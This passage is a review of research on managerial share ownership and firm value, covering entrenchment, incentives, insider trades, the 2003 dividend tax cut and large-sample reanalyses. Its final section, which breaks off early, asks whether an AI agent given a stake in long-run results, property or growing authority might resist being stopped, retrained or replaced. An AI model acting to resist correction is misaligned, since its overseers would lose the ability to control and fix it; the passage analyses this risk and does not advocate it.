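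The instruments were functions of z, which predict ownership well and explain only about 0.5% of the variation in model Q. They look excellent by the usual statistical standards, yet the estimated relation between ownership and Q is still hump-shaped. Coles and colleagues admit that z is not a proper instrument, since it is one of the hidden causes, and nothing in their model moves ownership independently. The exercise therefore shows that a bad instrument can look good. It counts against firm size and volatility, the instruments that Himmelberg and colleagues used, because in the model both depend on y, which also determines Q. It would not count against an instrument that moved ownership at random, such as a real lottery.

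The 2007 version also reports two-stage least squares estimates, using instruments like those in earlier studies. The estimated slope was about 15, an increase in Q of 0.15 per percentage point of ownership, although the true slope was zero. The estimate was significant with sales as the measure of firm size, but not with assets.

Unobserved differences between firms and managers can distort results in other areas of corporate finance too. In *An Empirical Assessment of Empirical Corporate Finance*, Coles and Li (2023) added firm and manager fixed effects to representative regressions from 20 areas of the field, which changed the conclusions about the main variables in all 20. Tobin's Q was among the outcomes that firms' observable characteristics explained worst.

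### Joint choice with private benefits

In *Controlling Shareholders and Firm Value*, Larraín and Tapia (2012) also model value and ownership as determined together. Founders bargain with outside investors over who will run the firm. Whoever is in control could steal a fraction of the firm's capital, so that person must own enough of the firm to prefer not to steal. Q in this model is the talent of the person in control, which is either high or low.

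Talented founders can be trusted with the smallest stakes, because they gain the most from running the firm honestly. Less talented founders need larger ones. Outside investors need larger stakes still, because their alternative is only a bank deposit. As ownership becomes more concentrated, these groups enter the market one after another, and average talent falls, rises and falls again. Control sometimes goes to a richer person rather than a more talented one, because the richer person can finance a larger firm.

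Larraín and Tapia simulated 25,000 such firms and fitted a curve that can turn twice. Value rose until the controlling shareholder owned about 15%, fell until the stake reached about 80%, and then rose again. Listed Chilean firms from 1990 to 2009 showed a similar pattern, with turns at about 25% and 75%. The first Chilean turn is uncertain because ownership concentration was below 20% in only 1.5% of the observations. Morck and colleagues found the same shape, but here it concerns controlling shareholders, who need not be managers.

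*CEO attributes, compensation, and firm value* (Page, 2018) came closer to testing entrenchment by including the chief executive's influence over the board in a model of pay and effort. In the model, removing that influence would raise shareholder value by 1.74% in the typical firm, while making chief executives indifferent to risk would raise it by 16.12%. This suggests that the influence reduces shareholder value only slightly on average. However, these estimates are for the typical firm, not one whose founder holds 30% of the votes, and influence over the board is only one source of protection for managers.

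Since such different models can produce similar curves, the shape of the curve cannot show which is right. Their predictions differ more about what would happen if a manager's stake fell from 30% to 10% for reasons unrelated to the firm. The firm's value should rise if the manager had been entrenched, fall if the stake had mainly been an incentive, and hardly change if the model fitted by Coles and colleagues is correct.

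## Studies of changes in ownership and of outside shocks

Several researchers have tried to better separate cause from effect by studying changes in managers' stakes. Some tracked managers' own purchases and sales of shares. Others used a tax cut that changed how much a given stake was worth to its owner.

### Share prices when insiders buy

A quadratic curve implies a particular reaction to a purchase. Let m be the insiders' stake beforehand and Δ (delta) the fraction of the company they buy. If Q = c + a·m + b·m², the purchase changes Q by

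a·Δ + b·Δ² + 2b·Δ·m

Lasting features of the firm, such as a famous brand, are part of c and cancel out. If b is negative, the same purchase adds less value when insiders already own more, and beyond some stake it reduces value.

McConnell, Servaes and Lins (2008), in *Changes in insider ownership and changes in the market value of the firm*, tested this on 4,141 open-market purchases by officers and directors of 1,700 American companies between 1994 and 1999. They measured how much each share price outperformed the market over six days, starting when the insider reported the purchase to the regulator. Because little else about a firm usually changes in six days, this partly answers Zhou's objection that a year of other news can hide the effect of a small change in ownership.

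Shares outperformed the market by 0.94% on average. The estimated coefficients were 0.58 on Δ, −1.58 on Δ² and −1.10 on Δ·m, with p-values of 0.04, 0.07 and 0.07. All three have the predicted sign, but the third should be twice the second and is instead smaller in magnitude. McConnell and colleagues call this "the fly in the ointment", though the mismatch could be due to chance. When they forced the third to be twice the second, the coefficients became 0.38, −0.49 and −0.98. The table gives the price reactions that each set of coefficients implies for a purchase of 1% of the company.

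| Insiders' stake before the purchase | Main estimates | With the ratio forced |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.51% | +0.33% |
| 20% | +0.34% | +0.18% |
| 40% | +0.12% | −0.02% |
| 60% | −0.10% | −0.21% |

For very small purchases, the reaction turns negative at a stake of about 53% in the main estimates and 39% in the forced version. The 39% figure is close to the 37.6% peak that McConnell and Servaes found in their 1986 data.

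The effects are small. For insiders who own 10%, buying another 1% of the company implies a price rise of about 0.45%, whereas the 1986 curve implies a rise in Q of 0.022 from about 1.5, or nearly 1.5%. The median purchase was only 0.15% of the company, which implies a price reaction of less than 0.1%. By comparison, a quarter of reactions were below −3.5% and a quarter were above +4.8%.

There is also little evidence that purchases at high stakes reduce value. When McConnell and colleagues split the sample at the median stake of 13.8%, the slope on the size of the purchase was 0.70 below the median and 0.83 lower, or −0.13, above it. Larger purchases went with higher prices where insiders owned little, but with little change in price where they owned more. McConnell and Servaes had found a similar rise and plateau in 1990 when they fitted straight line segments.

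The main weakness is that insiders choose when to buy, and investors may take a purchase as a sign that the shares are undervalued. If so, larger purchases should raise the price more, but the size of the purchase, in percentage or dollar terms, had no relation on its own to the price reaction. This is stronger evidence against a signal that depends only on the size of the purchase than against one that also depends on who is buying. A director with 1% who spends her savings on more shares probably reveals confidence in the company, whereas a family with 45% may simply want a majority.

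McConnell and colleagues also tested whether insiders were adjusting their stakes towards the best level for their firm. They used the model of Himmelberg and colleagues to predict each firm's insider stake from its characteristics. Insiders did not generally own less than predicted before they bought, and the share price reaction to their purchases was unrelated to the gap between actual and predicted stakes. This is evidence against adjustment if the predicted stakes are close to the best ones, but the predictions reflect the stakes typical of similar firms, which may differ from the best.

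### Large increases and large decreases

Sales of shares also test the effect of ownership, since a manager who sells should lose some of the incentive to run the firm well. In *Managerial Ownership Dynamics and Firm Value*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2008) studied both increases and decreases in ownership from 1988 to 2003, using about 28,000 yearly observations of 4,900 American firms with a single class of shares. The combined stake of officers and directors fell by an average of one percentage point a year. It fell by more than 2.5 points in 21.3% of the observations and rose by more than 2.5 points in 12.3%. Most of the analysis concerns these large changes, because tiny ones reveal little.

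To reduce the problem of reverse causality, Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared the change in ownership in one year with the change in Q in the next. Next year's Q cannot have caused this year's purchase, although a manager who expects Q to rise may buy early. The comparison relies on a delay in what investors know, because they see the full change in ownership only when the company sends out its proxy statement, some months after the financial year ends. For example, Kenneth Lay, the chairman of Enron, promptly reported buying $2 million of its shares but did not immediately report selling $66 million worth shortly before the company collapsed.

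The table gives the change in Q in the year after a large change in ownership, with standard errors in brackets. Both columns include firm fixed effects and other controls.

| Change in managers' stake | Without controls for past share returns and trading volume | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Increase of at least 2.5 points | +0.055 (0.023) | +0.061 (0.023) |
| Decrease of at least 2.5 points | −0.085 (0.023) | −0.015 (0.023) |

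Past returns matter because managers tend to sell after their firm has done well, and Q tends to fall after strong returns whether or not they sell. Fabisik and colleagues add that the shares of successful firms are easier to sell. With these controls, a large increase in managerial ownership is still associated with a rise in Q of about 5% for the typical firm that has one, but a large decrease has no clear effect. The median large increase is 5.2 percentage points, so the gain is about a fifth of the 0.31 rise in Q that Morck and colleagues associated with the first 5% of ownership.

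This asymmetry is hard to reconcile with the incentive account. If managers waste less after their stake rises from 10% to 15%, they should waste more after it falls from 15% to 10%.

Entrenchment does not easily explain the result either. Managers owned 34% of the firm on average before a large decrease and 24% afterwards. Losing so many votes should have made at least some of them easier to discipline, and their firms more valuable. Before a large increase, managers already owned 27% on average, so many of them were adding votes at a level where entrenchment is supposed to be a danger, yet Q rose. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for a nonmonotonic relation by letting the effect vary with managers' existing stake and by splitting the firms into fifths according to that stake. They found no range in which large purchases reduced value or large sales increased it.

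Managers may time their sales to avoid damaging the value of their remaining shares. A young firm may need its founder to own a lot of shares, both to raise money and to reassure outside investors. Once the firm is established and the founder has a good reputation, the founder can sell without alarming investors. The incentive account could therefore still hold even though the data contain few harmful sales. The entrenchment account could also still hold if managers sell only shares whose votes they don't need to keep their jobs. But in both cases the estimate applies only to sales that managers were willing to make, so it does not show what would happen if a law forced them to sell.

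The asymmetry may also be partly due to chance. The estimates are consistent with a loss of up to about 0.061 after a large decrease, the same size as the estimated gain after a large increase. If the two estimates are roughly independent, the difference in size between the estimated gain and loss is only about 1.4 times its standard error.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that Q rose when officers' holdings increased, but that increases in other directors' holdings had no significant relation to Q. In 1988, by contrast, Morck and colleagues had found similar curves for the top two officers and the rest of the board. For the years from 1996, Fahlenbrach and Stulz could also identify how the shares were acquired. Q rose by about 0.011 for each percentage point that officers bought in the market or directly from the company, and by 0.026 for each point they gained when options vested (became exercisable).

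The result for officers makes sense if incentives matter, because officers run the company. But vesting has a larger effect than purchases do, even though it changes incentives less. An officer whose options vest already stood to gain from a higher share price, and the options carry no votes until the officer exercises them. Fahlenbrach and Stulz reply that officers' options typically vest within about two years, so many of them are fairly new. Even so, something other than a sudden improvement in incentives probably explains part of the rise in Q.

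Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results also conflict with those of McConnell and colleagues, who found that the effect of a purchase depended on the stake already held. Fahlenbrach and Stulz point to differences in the years covered and in the size of the changes, since their large changes are at least sixteen times the median purchase in McConnell and colleagues' study. It would still be odd for entrenchment to appear in purchases of 0.15% but not in purchases of 5%.

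### Dollars instead of percentages

Because percentage stakes change slowly, *Reexamining the managerial ownership effect on firm value* (Benson and Davidson, 2009) replaces them with pay-performance semi-elasticity, which relates the dollar change in a manager's wealth to the percentage change in the firm's value. If a chief executive owns 2% of a company worth $500 million, a 1% rise in the share price makes the executive $100,000 richer. If the company's value doubles, a further 1% rise is worth $200,000, although the stake is still 2%.

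This measure varies much more within each firm, and using it made the hump reappear even with the fixed effects that had removed it in the 1999 study by Himmelberg and colleagues. The hump also remained under two-stage and three-stage least squares, which use instruments.

The main difficulty is that the firm's market value affects both Q and the dollar value of the manager's shares. A good year raises both, so they can rise together even if the manager behaves exactly as before. Valid instruments would remove this link, but earlier researchers struggled to find any. The downward half of the hump is harder to explain this way, because the link alone would make Q rise with the dollar value of the manager's shares throughout.

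Benson and Davidson attribute the fall to risk aversion, which Fama and Jensen had noted as a drawback of owners with too much of their wealth in one business. This effect comes entirely from the shares' cash-flow rights, so it would arise even if the shares had no votes and the board could dismiss the manager at any time.

### Where outside discipline is weak

If entrenchment explains the fall in value at large stakes, the fall should be absent where discipline comes from something the manager's votes cannot weaken, such as competition from lower-cost rivals. In the earlier worked example, firm value kept rising with the manager's stake when outsiders could undo 80% of the diversion however large that stake was. This prediction is a sharper test than a hump across all firms, because hidden patents or differences in firm size might also produce a hump but give no obvious reason for it to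 disappear under strong competition.

*CEO ownership, external governance, and risk-taking* (Kim and Lu, 2011) reports that the relation between the chief executive's stake and Q was hump-shaped where outside governance was weak and insignificant where it was strong.

An earlier draft, *CEO Share Ownership and Firm Valuation* (2009), sets out the reasoning and the data. Where outside pressure is strong, shareholders can set the executive's stake at a level that suits the firm, so the stake has no relation to value, as Demsetz argued. Where that pressure is weak, the executive can influence the terms of his own pay and may end up with too few shares or too many. Both sides of the older debate could therefore be right about different firms.

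Kim and Lu's draft covers 2,482 American firms from 1992 to 2006, in which chief executives owned 2.8% of the shares on average. They first repeated Himmelberg and colleagues' 1999 regression with the holdings of up to five top executives and also found no relation between ownership and firm value. But the database covered the same number of executives throughout for only 99 of the firms, so a recorded stake could rise or fall when nobody had traded. When they kept only the years with all five executives, they found a significant hump-shaped relation, which came from firms under weak outside governance. Some of the earlier evidence against such a relation may therefore reflect errors in measuring ownership, though the 1999 study used different data.

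They measured outside governance by competition and by the concentration of institutional ownership. For competition, they used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares in an industry, which is lower when there is more competition. Four equal firms give 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, while one firm with 70% of the market and three with 10% each give 0.52. For institutional ownership, they used a measure based on the squared holdings of the five largest institutions, since an institution with 8% of a company has more reason to watch its managers than one with 0.5%. They did not use a common index of takeover defences, because firms choose their own defences and may set them together with the executive's stake.

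Competition fits the entrenchment argument better than institutional ownership, because a chief executive can outvote a pension fund in a board election. If institutions discipline managers mainly through their votes, firms with powerful institutions have more discipline to lose as the executive's stake grows, so their value could fall further. However, Kim and Lu found the same pattern with both measures. Perhaps large institutions exert pressure that a manager's votes do not block, for example by threatening to sell their shares. Or both measures may reflect some other difference between the firms.

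The draft tries several remedies for endogeneity:

- Fixed effects for each pairing of a chief executive with a firm, which remove the executive's lasting talent as well as the firm's lasting features. The results held.
- The previous year's stake in place of the current one. The results held again.
- Three joint equations like those in Cho's 1998 study. The hump appeared in the full sample and under weak governance, but not under strong governance.
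- The instruments from the 1999 study, combined with fixed effects. No relation appeared under either weak or strong governance.

Kim and Lu attribute the last result to imprecise estimates. They then restricted the regression to firms with the weakest governance and found the hump again. This is consistent with their argument, but a smaller sample usually makes estimates less precise, and they chose the restriction after the first attempt had failed. The earlier objections to using firm size and volatility as instruments also apply here.

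Competition and institutional ownership are not assigned at random. Industries with few rivals may also have older firms or slower growth, which could affect how ownership and value are related. The published article gives two reasons why firm value falls when managers own very large stakes, entrenchment and a reluctance to take risks, and uses research spending to study the second. Weak governance could make either problem worse, since a strong board might stop an executive from wasting money and also push a cautious one into risky research. The comparison therefore supports the idea that outside discipline limits the harm from a large stake, but it does not establish how much of that harm comes from the manager's voting power.

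### The 2003 dividend tax cut

In 2003 the United States cut the top federal tax rate on dividends from 38.6% to 15%. A manager who pays the top rate and owns 10% of a company receives 10 cents of every dollar it pays in dividends. After tax, those 10 cents were worth 6.1 cents before the cut and 8.5 cents after it. A company jet was worth as much to the manager as before, so the manager had more reason than before to pay out money rather than spend it on a jet. Neither the manager nor the board chose this change, so it is closer to the ideal of assigning incentives by lottery than any purchase of shares is.

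The cut raised the after-tax value of managers' cash-flow rights without changing their voting rights. It can therefore help researchers test the incentive effect separately, but not the effect of extra votes.

Sun (2015) used the dividend tax cut in a difference-in-differences study, which compares changes in performance between firms more and less exposed to an event. Fabisik and colleagues cite a later version by Li, Sun and Yannelis (2017). Firms were more exposed if their managers held larger stakes. For each dollar of dividends the firm paid, a manager with 1% of the shares kept only about a quarter of a cent more after the cut, while one with 30% kept seven cents more.

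Firm performance improved after the tax cut, and it improved most where managers held intermediate stakes. The improvement was also larger in firms with more severe agency problems and in firms whose governance was weak in other ways. Sun interprets this as what agency theory predicts, because managers with tiny stakes gained too little from the tax cut to change their behaviour, and managers with very large stakes may have been wasting little already.

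Unlike the hump from 1988, this one describes the improvement in performance rather than the level of firm value. Suppose better incentives raise a firm's performance by 1% where managers own 2%, by 4% where they own 15% and by 2% where they own 50%. The gains form a hump, but every firm improved. Such a result supports the incentive effect and suggests that it weakens when managers own large stakes, but it is not evidence that high ownership harms a firm.

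A new tax can affect firms directly, a weakness of the design that Himmelberg and colleagues foresaw when they suggested using tax changes. Lower dividend taxes make dividend-paying shares more attractive to outside investors too, and may make it cheaper for some firms to raise money. Firms with large managerial stakes also tend to be smaller and younger, so they might have recovered differently from the 2001 recession even without the tax cut. Comparing changes instead of levels does not remove such differences in how firms respond to the same economic conditions.

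Duong (2016), in *CEO Ownership and Firm Performance*, used the same tax cut to test whether each firm has its own best stake. Among dividend-paying firms, performance and investment efficiency improved only where the chief executive's ownership moved closer to its estimated best level, and worsened where it moved further away. This result is expected from the earlier example with best stakes of 5% and 30%, but it conflicts with the finding of McConnell and colleagues that the distance from a predicted stake did not matter. Both tests depend on how well a statistical model estimates the best stake, so neither is decisive.

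The tax cut also exposed managers to more risk. If a project might bring a company $100 million in extra dividends or nothing, a manager who owned 10% of the shares would previously have kept either $6.1 million or nothing after tax. After the cut, the manager would keep either $8.5 million or nothing. Ma's *Payout Taxation and Corporate Investment* separates this effect from the improvement in incentives by studying innovation around the time of the cut. Better incentives led firms to put more resources into innovation and to get more out of it. Greater aversion to risk reduced the amount of innovation and shifted it towards safer, more incremental work.

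These results support Benson and Davidson's explanation for the downward half of the curve, at least for innovation.

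## Larger samples and reanalysis: whether the curve survives

Most of the studies that found a hump used samples of prominent companies, such as the Fortune 500 or the firms that Value Line covers. Ownership figures for these companies were easy to get, whereas a researcher studying small firms had to read thousands of filings. Two groups of researchers have since collected figures for a much broader range of listed American companies. In both datasets, firms whose managers own more tend to be worth less, and the decline begins at the smallest stakes.

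### A downward slope in 56,903 observations

Fabisik and colleagues started with the ownership data that Fahlenbrach and Stulz had used for 1988 to 2003. For later years, they wrote a program that searched company filings for phrases such as "all executive officers and directors as a group" and recorded the percentage that followed. Its figures had a correlation of 0.98 with a set that a commercial provider had collected by hand. After excluding banks, utilities and companies with two classes of shares, they had 56,903 yearly observations of 8,049 firms from 1988 to 2015. Officers and directors owned an average of 20% of a firm's shares, with a median of 12%.

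The regressions, run separately for each year, use the controls from the 1999 study by Himmelberg and colleagues and give each industry its own baseline. The table gives the average slopes, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

| Form | All firms | 500 largest by sales |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.30* | −0.07 |
| Segment up to 5% | −1.74* | +0.89* |
| Segment from 5% to 25% | −0.73* | +0.53* |
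| Segment above 25% | +0.02 | −0.81* |
| Quadratic | Low at 45.6% | Peak at about 25% |

For all firms, the quadratic is U-shaped. But the stake is 50% or less in 90% of the observations, so almost all firms are on the downward side. Predicted Q falls by 0.23 between zero ownership and the low point, compared with an average Q of 1.93.

The downward slope doesn't depend on the version of Q that Bartlett and Partnoy criticised. When Fabisik and colleagues switched to a measure that counts intangible assets in the denominator, the straight-line slope was −0.46 and still significant. The upward half of the U is less secure, because the squared term was no longer significant with this measure.

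Among the 500 largest firms, value again rises and then falls as managerial ownership increases, as in the older studies. The curve is closer to McConnell and Servaes's than to the one from 1988, since value keeps rising well past 5% ownership. Q rises by only about 0.09 from zero ownership to the peak.

The evidence for this hump depends on the method. Fabisik and colleagues also pooled all the years in one regression, with standard errors that allow for repeated observations of the same company. The negative slope for all firms stayed significant. For the 500 largest, the rise lost significance and only the fall above 25% remained. When they used the actual Fortune 500 firms, with about half as many observations, most estimates were insignificant.

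### Founders who cannot sell

Their explanation for the downward slope starts before a company lists its shares. A private company has no scattered shareholders, so its insiders own most of it. They still own a lot after the initial public offering (IPO), usually more than they want to keep, because having most of their wealth in a single business is risky.

Whether founders can sell their shares depends on how liquid the shares are, meaning how easily someone can trade a large number without moving the price. Suppose two founders each want to sell three million shares and limit their sales to a tenth of daily trading to avoid pushing the price down. If investors trade 500,000 of the first company's shares a day, its founder can sell 50,000 a day and finish in 60 trading days, about three months. If they trade only 5,000 of the second company's shares a day, its founder can sell 500 a day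 and needs 24 years.

Successful companies tend to have more liquid shares. Analysts follow them, large institutions want to own them, and a good record makes buyers less afraid that a selling insider knows something bad. A growing company may also issue new shares, which reduces the founder's percentage unless the founder buys some of them. Ten years after the IPO, a successful company therefore has a high Q and a small managerial stake, while a struggling one has a low Q and a founder who still owns a large stake that few people want to buy. A regression on the two companies gives a negative slope even if the founder's stake has no effect on value.

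The explanation also fits Fahlenbrach and Stulz's finding that Q responded more clearly to managers' large purchases than to their large sales. A founder may sell only because selling has become cheap, so a sale is weak evidence about the company's prospects. Buying more shares when one already has too much money in the company is a stronger sign of confidence.

### Testing each step

To measure liquidity, Fabisik and colleagues used a ratio that relates price movements to the amount of trading:

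illiquidity = average over the year's trading days of (size of the day's return ÷ dollar value of the day's trading)

A 2% price move on $100,000 of trading gives a value of this ratio a thousand times higher than the same move on $100 million. They repeated each test with another measure, based largely on how often a share's price doesn't change from one day to the next. They then calculated the fraction of each firm's years on the stock market in which its shares were among the most liquid quarter.

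In the quarter of the sample with the worst trading histories, Q fell as ownership rose, up to a stake of 48% using the ratio and 54% using the other measure. In the quarter with the best histories, Q rose with ownership up to a stake of 57% and then fell using the ratio, but had no significant relation to ownership using the other measure.

This split supports the explanation, but if trading history produces the negative slope, the slope should be weaker among firms with similar histories. Within the group with poor histories, however, predicted Q falls by 0.15 or 0.34 to its low point, depending on the measure, compared with 0.23 for all firms. Perhaps even these firms differ enough in how easily their insiders can sell to produce the slope. Otherwise, something besides liquidity must be lowering the value of firms with large insider stakes.

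Past liquidity predicts current ownership. Managers owned 11 to 13 percentage points less of firms that had always been in the most liquid quarter than of firms that had never been in it. They owned 11 to 19 points more of firms that had always been in the least liquid quarter than of firms that had never been in it.

Fabisik and colleagues also looked at how far managers' stakes had fallen since each firm entered the data. A fall from 30% to 10% was associated with a Q about 4% higher, and the difference was about twice as large for firms they could follow from the IPO. They point out that this contradicts the idea that smaller stakes weaken incentives and so reduce value. The result is consistent with the entrenchment argument, however, because a manager who goes from 30% to 10% gives up a lot of votes and becomes easier to discipline.

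Two stock market reforms allowed a better test of whether liquidity causes managers to reduce their stakes. In 1997, regulators changed the trading rules on Nasdaq, where dealers had apparently not been competing hard, and trading costs there fell relative to the other exchanges. Over the following years, managers' stakes in Nasdaq firms fell by about 1.5 percentage points relative to those elsewhere. There was no sign of a difference in the year before the reform, which makes it less likely that the two groups were already diverging.

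In 2001, American exchanges finished replacing prices in sixteenths of a dollar with prices in cents. This reduced trading costs most for large, heavily traded companies, so Fabisik and colleagues compared the largest third of firms with the smallest third. Managers' stakes in the large firms fell by 1.4 points relative to those in the small firms in the year of the change, but the difference was not statistically significant over the whole period after the reform. The comparison is weaker than the one for Nasdaq because large and small companies may have fared differently after the collapse of internet shares in 2000.

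These reforms show that easier trading can reduce managers' stakes, but they can't show how smaller stakes affect firm value. At the estimated slope of −0.30, a 1.5-point fall in managers' stakes would change Q by less than 0.005, which is too small to detect among the other influences on share prices. Easier trading may also raise a share's price directly, so the reforms would not make good instrumental variables for ownership.

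The last step concerns past success. Firms that had often been in the top quarter for sales growth had more liquid shares and higher Qs, as the explanation requires. But in their 2018 version, Fabisik and colleagues tested these relations one at a time and did not show that the slope on ownership disappears when the regression also includes past growth and liquidity. They kept the same explanation when they published the work in 2021.

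### What remains of the entrenchment argument

The usual explanation for a low Q at a firm with a large managerial stake is that the manager wastes money because nobody can remove him. If Fabisik and colleagues are right, the poor results came first and are the reason he still owns so much. In that case, forcing him to cut his stake from 40% to 10% would not repair the business, and he might have to sell his shares at a very low price.

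Where the decline occurs also counts against the usual reading. In the sample of all firms, the slope is steepest below 5% ownership, where a manager's votes offer hardly any protection, and flat above 25%, where they offer a great deal. If entrenchment through votes caused the decline, it should occur above 5%.

A founder who can't sell shares also keeps the votes that come with them. If the company has done badly for ten years and the founder still runs it with 40% of the votes, the founder may be both entrenched and unable to sell. Bad management may have caused the poor results that made the shares hard to sell. Past performance would then be part of the harm that entrenchment does, and treating it as a separate cause would hide that harm.

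Liquidity cannot explain the hump among the largest companies, because their shares are easy to trade and their managers can hold roughly as much as they like. The hump could come from incentives and entrenchment, from the differences in size and productivity that Coles and colleagues modelled, or partly from chance, given how much it weakens when the method changes. The sample also leaves out companies with two classes of shares, where founders most often have firm control of the company with a small claim on its profits.

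### Four older studies on newer data

Basu, Paeglis and Toffanin (2020), in *Insider ownership and firm value*, asked whether earlier researchers had disagreed because they studied different firms. They collected ownership data by hand for 98% of eligible American companies in 2004, 2009 and 2014, which gave them 7,706 observations. Unlike Fabisik and colleagues, they included companies with two share classes, and they measured officers' and directors' voting rights.

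They then repeated four influential studies, first on a recent sample chosen by each study's original method and then on all their firms. The four were by Morck and colleagues, McConnell and Servaes, Himmelberg and colleagues, and Anup Agrawal and Charles Knoeber, whose 1996 study covered large firms. The turning points in the table follow from the published coefficients.

| Study repeated | Recent sample like the original | All firms |
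|---|---|---|
| Morck and colleagues | Fortune 500: only the fall above 25% is significant | Falls up to 25%, then flat |
| McConnell and Servaes | Value Line firms: weak rise to 17%, then a fall | Weak U, low at 50% |
| Agrawal and Knoeber | Forbes 500: weak rise to 23%, then a fall | U, low at 45% |
| Himmelberg and colleagues | Random draws of 398 firms: usually nothing significant | U, low at 45% |

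With the 1988 breaks, the slopes for all firms are −2.22, −0.42 and +0.10, close to the −1.74, −0.73 and +0.02 that Fabisik and colleagues found. This agreement is reassuring about the data, though the two samples share many companies and years.

The McConnell and Servaes result in the table depends on how the regression controls for firm size. The original study used assets in dollars, so a difference of $1 billion counted the same for a small company as for a large one. With that control, Basu and colleagues found no significant relation across all firms. The U appeared only when they used the logarithm of assets, which treats each doubling of size alike.

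The last row suggests that the null result from 1999 could be due to the small sample. Himmelberg and colleagues had found ownership data for only 398 of their firms, and those without data were mostly small. Basu and colleagues dropped the smallest third of their own firms and drew 1,000 random samples of 398 from the rest. In about 63% of these samples, neither ownership term was significant, even though both were clearly significant in the full data. The test used regressions without firm fixed effects, so it does not settle Himmelberg and colleagues' argument that hidden differences between firms produce the curve.

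### Letting the data choose the shape

Basu and colleagues used a smoothing method called LOESS to avoid assuming a quadratic curve or fixed breaks. To estimate Q at 20% ownership, for example, LOESS fits a line only to firms with stakes near 20% and gives the nearest ones the most weight. It repeats this at every other level of ownership and joins the estimates.

Without controls, Q rose until insiders owned about 20%, fell until they owned about 85%, and then rose again. When Basu and colleagues next used a related method that controls for firm size, the curve nearly reversed, with Q falling until insiders owned about 65% and rising after that.

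Size has this effect because firms of different sizes dominate different parts of the curve. Insiders own less than 5% of the shares in 60% of the largest third of firms, but in only 7.5% of the smallest third. The left end of the curve therefore consists mostly of large firms, which have low Qs in this sample. As ownership increases, medium-sized firms, which have higher Qs, become more common, and the average rises. At higher stakes small firms dominate, and their Qs decline. The overall curve rises until insiders own 20% and then falls, but when the size groups are plotted separately, Q falls with ownership among large firms, rises among medium-sized firms and falls among small ones.

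Coles and colleagues had made a similar argument with a model in which differences in firm size produced most of the hump. Here the raw data show it without assumptions about managers' effort or shareholders' choices.

| Group | Shape without controls | Shape with size controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | Falls | Falls to 68%, then rises |
| Middle third | Rises | Falls to 52%, then rises |
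| Largest third | Falls | Falls to 80%, then rises |
| Youngest third since IPO | Rises to 15%, falls to 75%, rises | Falls to 50%, then rises |
| Oldest third since IPO | Falls | Falls |
| Outside the main S&P indexes | Rises to 20%, falls to 70%, rises | Falls to 60%, then rises |
| In the main S&P indexes | Falls to 2%, rises to 32%, falls | No clear pattern |
| Low institutional ownership | Rises to 20%, falls to 63%, rises | Falls to 45%, then rises |
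| High institutional ownership | Rises to 25%, then falls | No clear pattern |

Only firms with high institutional ownership show a simple hump, and only without the control for size. Basu and colleagues see a rough hump for index firms in their chart with size controlled, though they report no clear pattern in their summary. They conclude that no single curve describes American companies, and that a result from one sample should not be applied to another.

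Some of the turns in the table are probably due to chance. The method produces charts without significance tests, and Basu and colleagues concede that reading them is partly subjective. Insiders own more than 80% of the shares in fewer than 2% of the largest firms, so the upturn at 80% means little, and in practice value declines as insider ownership rises in large firms. In the S&P 500, more than three quarters of firms have insiders who own less than 5%, and only 5.5% have insiders who own more than 30%, so there is very little evidence on whether large stakes harm the very largest companies.

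The choice of firms does not explain every disagreement either. Basu and colleagues list 49 studies of American firms, and most of those that used large or index-listed companies report a hump or a rise. But a few studies of such companies found a U, including one from 2013 with its low point at 16% ownership. The studies also differ in how they measure ownership and which controls they use, and Basu and colleagues found that the controls can change the conclusion.

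### Problems in the older data

Randall Morck gave Basu and colleagues the data from the 1988 study. They matched 331 of the 371 firms to company accounts, and the results for these firms were similar to the original results. They then separated the 140 firms that still existed in 2003 from the 191 that did not. For officers' stakes up to 5%, the slope was 0.22 among the survivors and 6.38 among the others.

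Basu and colleagues infer that the firms that later disappeared were mainly responsible for the 1988 curve. The evidence is thin, since both slopes have standard errors of about 5 and chance could easily produce the difference. The 1996 data from Agrawal and Knoeber support the idea better, with a significant hump among the firms that disappeared and a U among the survivors. Companies often disappear because another company buys them, so a hump confined to these firms might fit Stulz's theory that the prospect of a takeover premium creates it. Testing that would require separating the firms that were bought from those that failed.

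Another problem affects ExecuComp, a database of executives' pay and shareholdings that many later studies used, including those by Coles and colleagues and by Kim and Lu. When a company joins the database, the provider may add figures for earlier years, a practice called backfilling. The database then includes the early years of small companies that grew enough to join, but omits small companies that never did. Basu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Stuart Gillan and others, who found that backfilling can change both the size and the shape of the estimated relation between ownership and value. Backfilling may therefore partly explain some of the humps from the 2000s.

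### Reviews that combine many studies

A meta-analysis combines estimates from separate studies, which helps when each is too small to be reliable. *A Meta‐Analytic Vision of the Effect of Ownership Structure on Firm Performance* pooled 33 studies and found that the effect of ownership varied with the country's corporate governance system, the performance measure, and whether the researchers had tried to correct for endogeneity. An average across such studies would be of little use to a particular board. Pooling also cannot remove a bias that the studies share, such as oversampling large companies.

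A more recent review, reported in Carrier Management (2024), covers executives' pay instead of their existing stakes. A team led by Denise Rousseau of Carnegie Mellon University examined 20 studies of financial incentives for chief executives, published between 1980 and 2023. Bonuses had a small effect on a company's return on assets the following year, and stock options had none. Unexercised options carry no votes, so they come close to an incentive without entrenchment. The result does not support a strong incentive effect, although one year's accounting profit would miss any benefit from research or new products that take longer to become profitable.

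## Whether a growing stake could lead an AI agent to resist correction

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. The people responsible for an agent sometimes need to stop it, retrain it, replace it or overrule it, and "correction" here means any of these.

Companies give managers shares so that managers bear some of the loss when they waste resources, and a developer might give an AI agent a stake in long-run results for the same reason. In the entrenchment account, a manager's growing stake also makes the manager harder to discipline. An agent's growing stake might similarly lead it to resist correction, but this comparison rests on premises that are harder to establish for software than for people.

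### What a stake could be

One kind of stake comes from training. In reinforcement learning, developers run a system many times and strengthen behaviour that earns a high score, called the reward. If the score depends on a shop's profit over the next year instead of on today's sales, the trained agent may act as though next year's profit mattered to it. An agent could also hold property, such as an account that receives 5% of the profit and pays for the agent's computing time. Or its authority could grow with success, so that an agent that invests $10,000 well might get $100,000 to invest next, and later the power to sign contracts.

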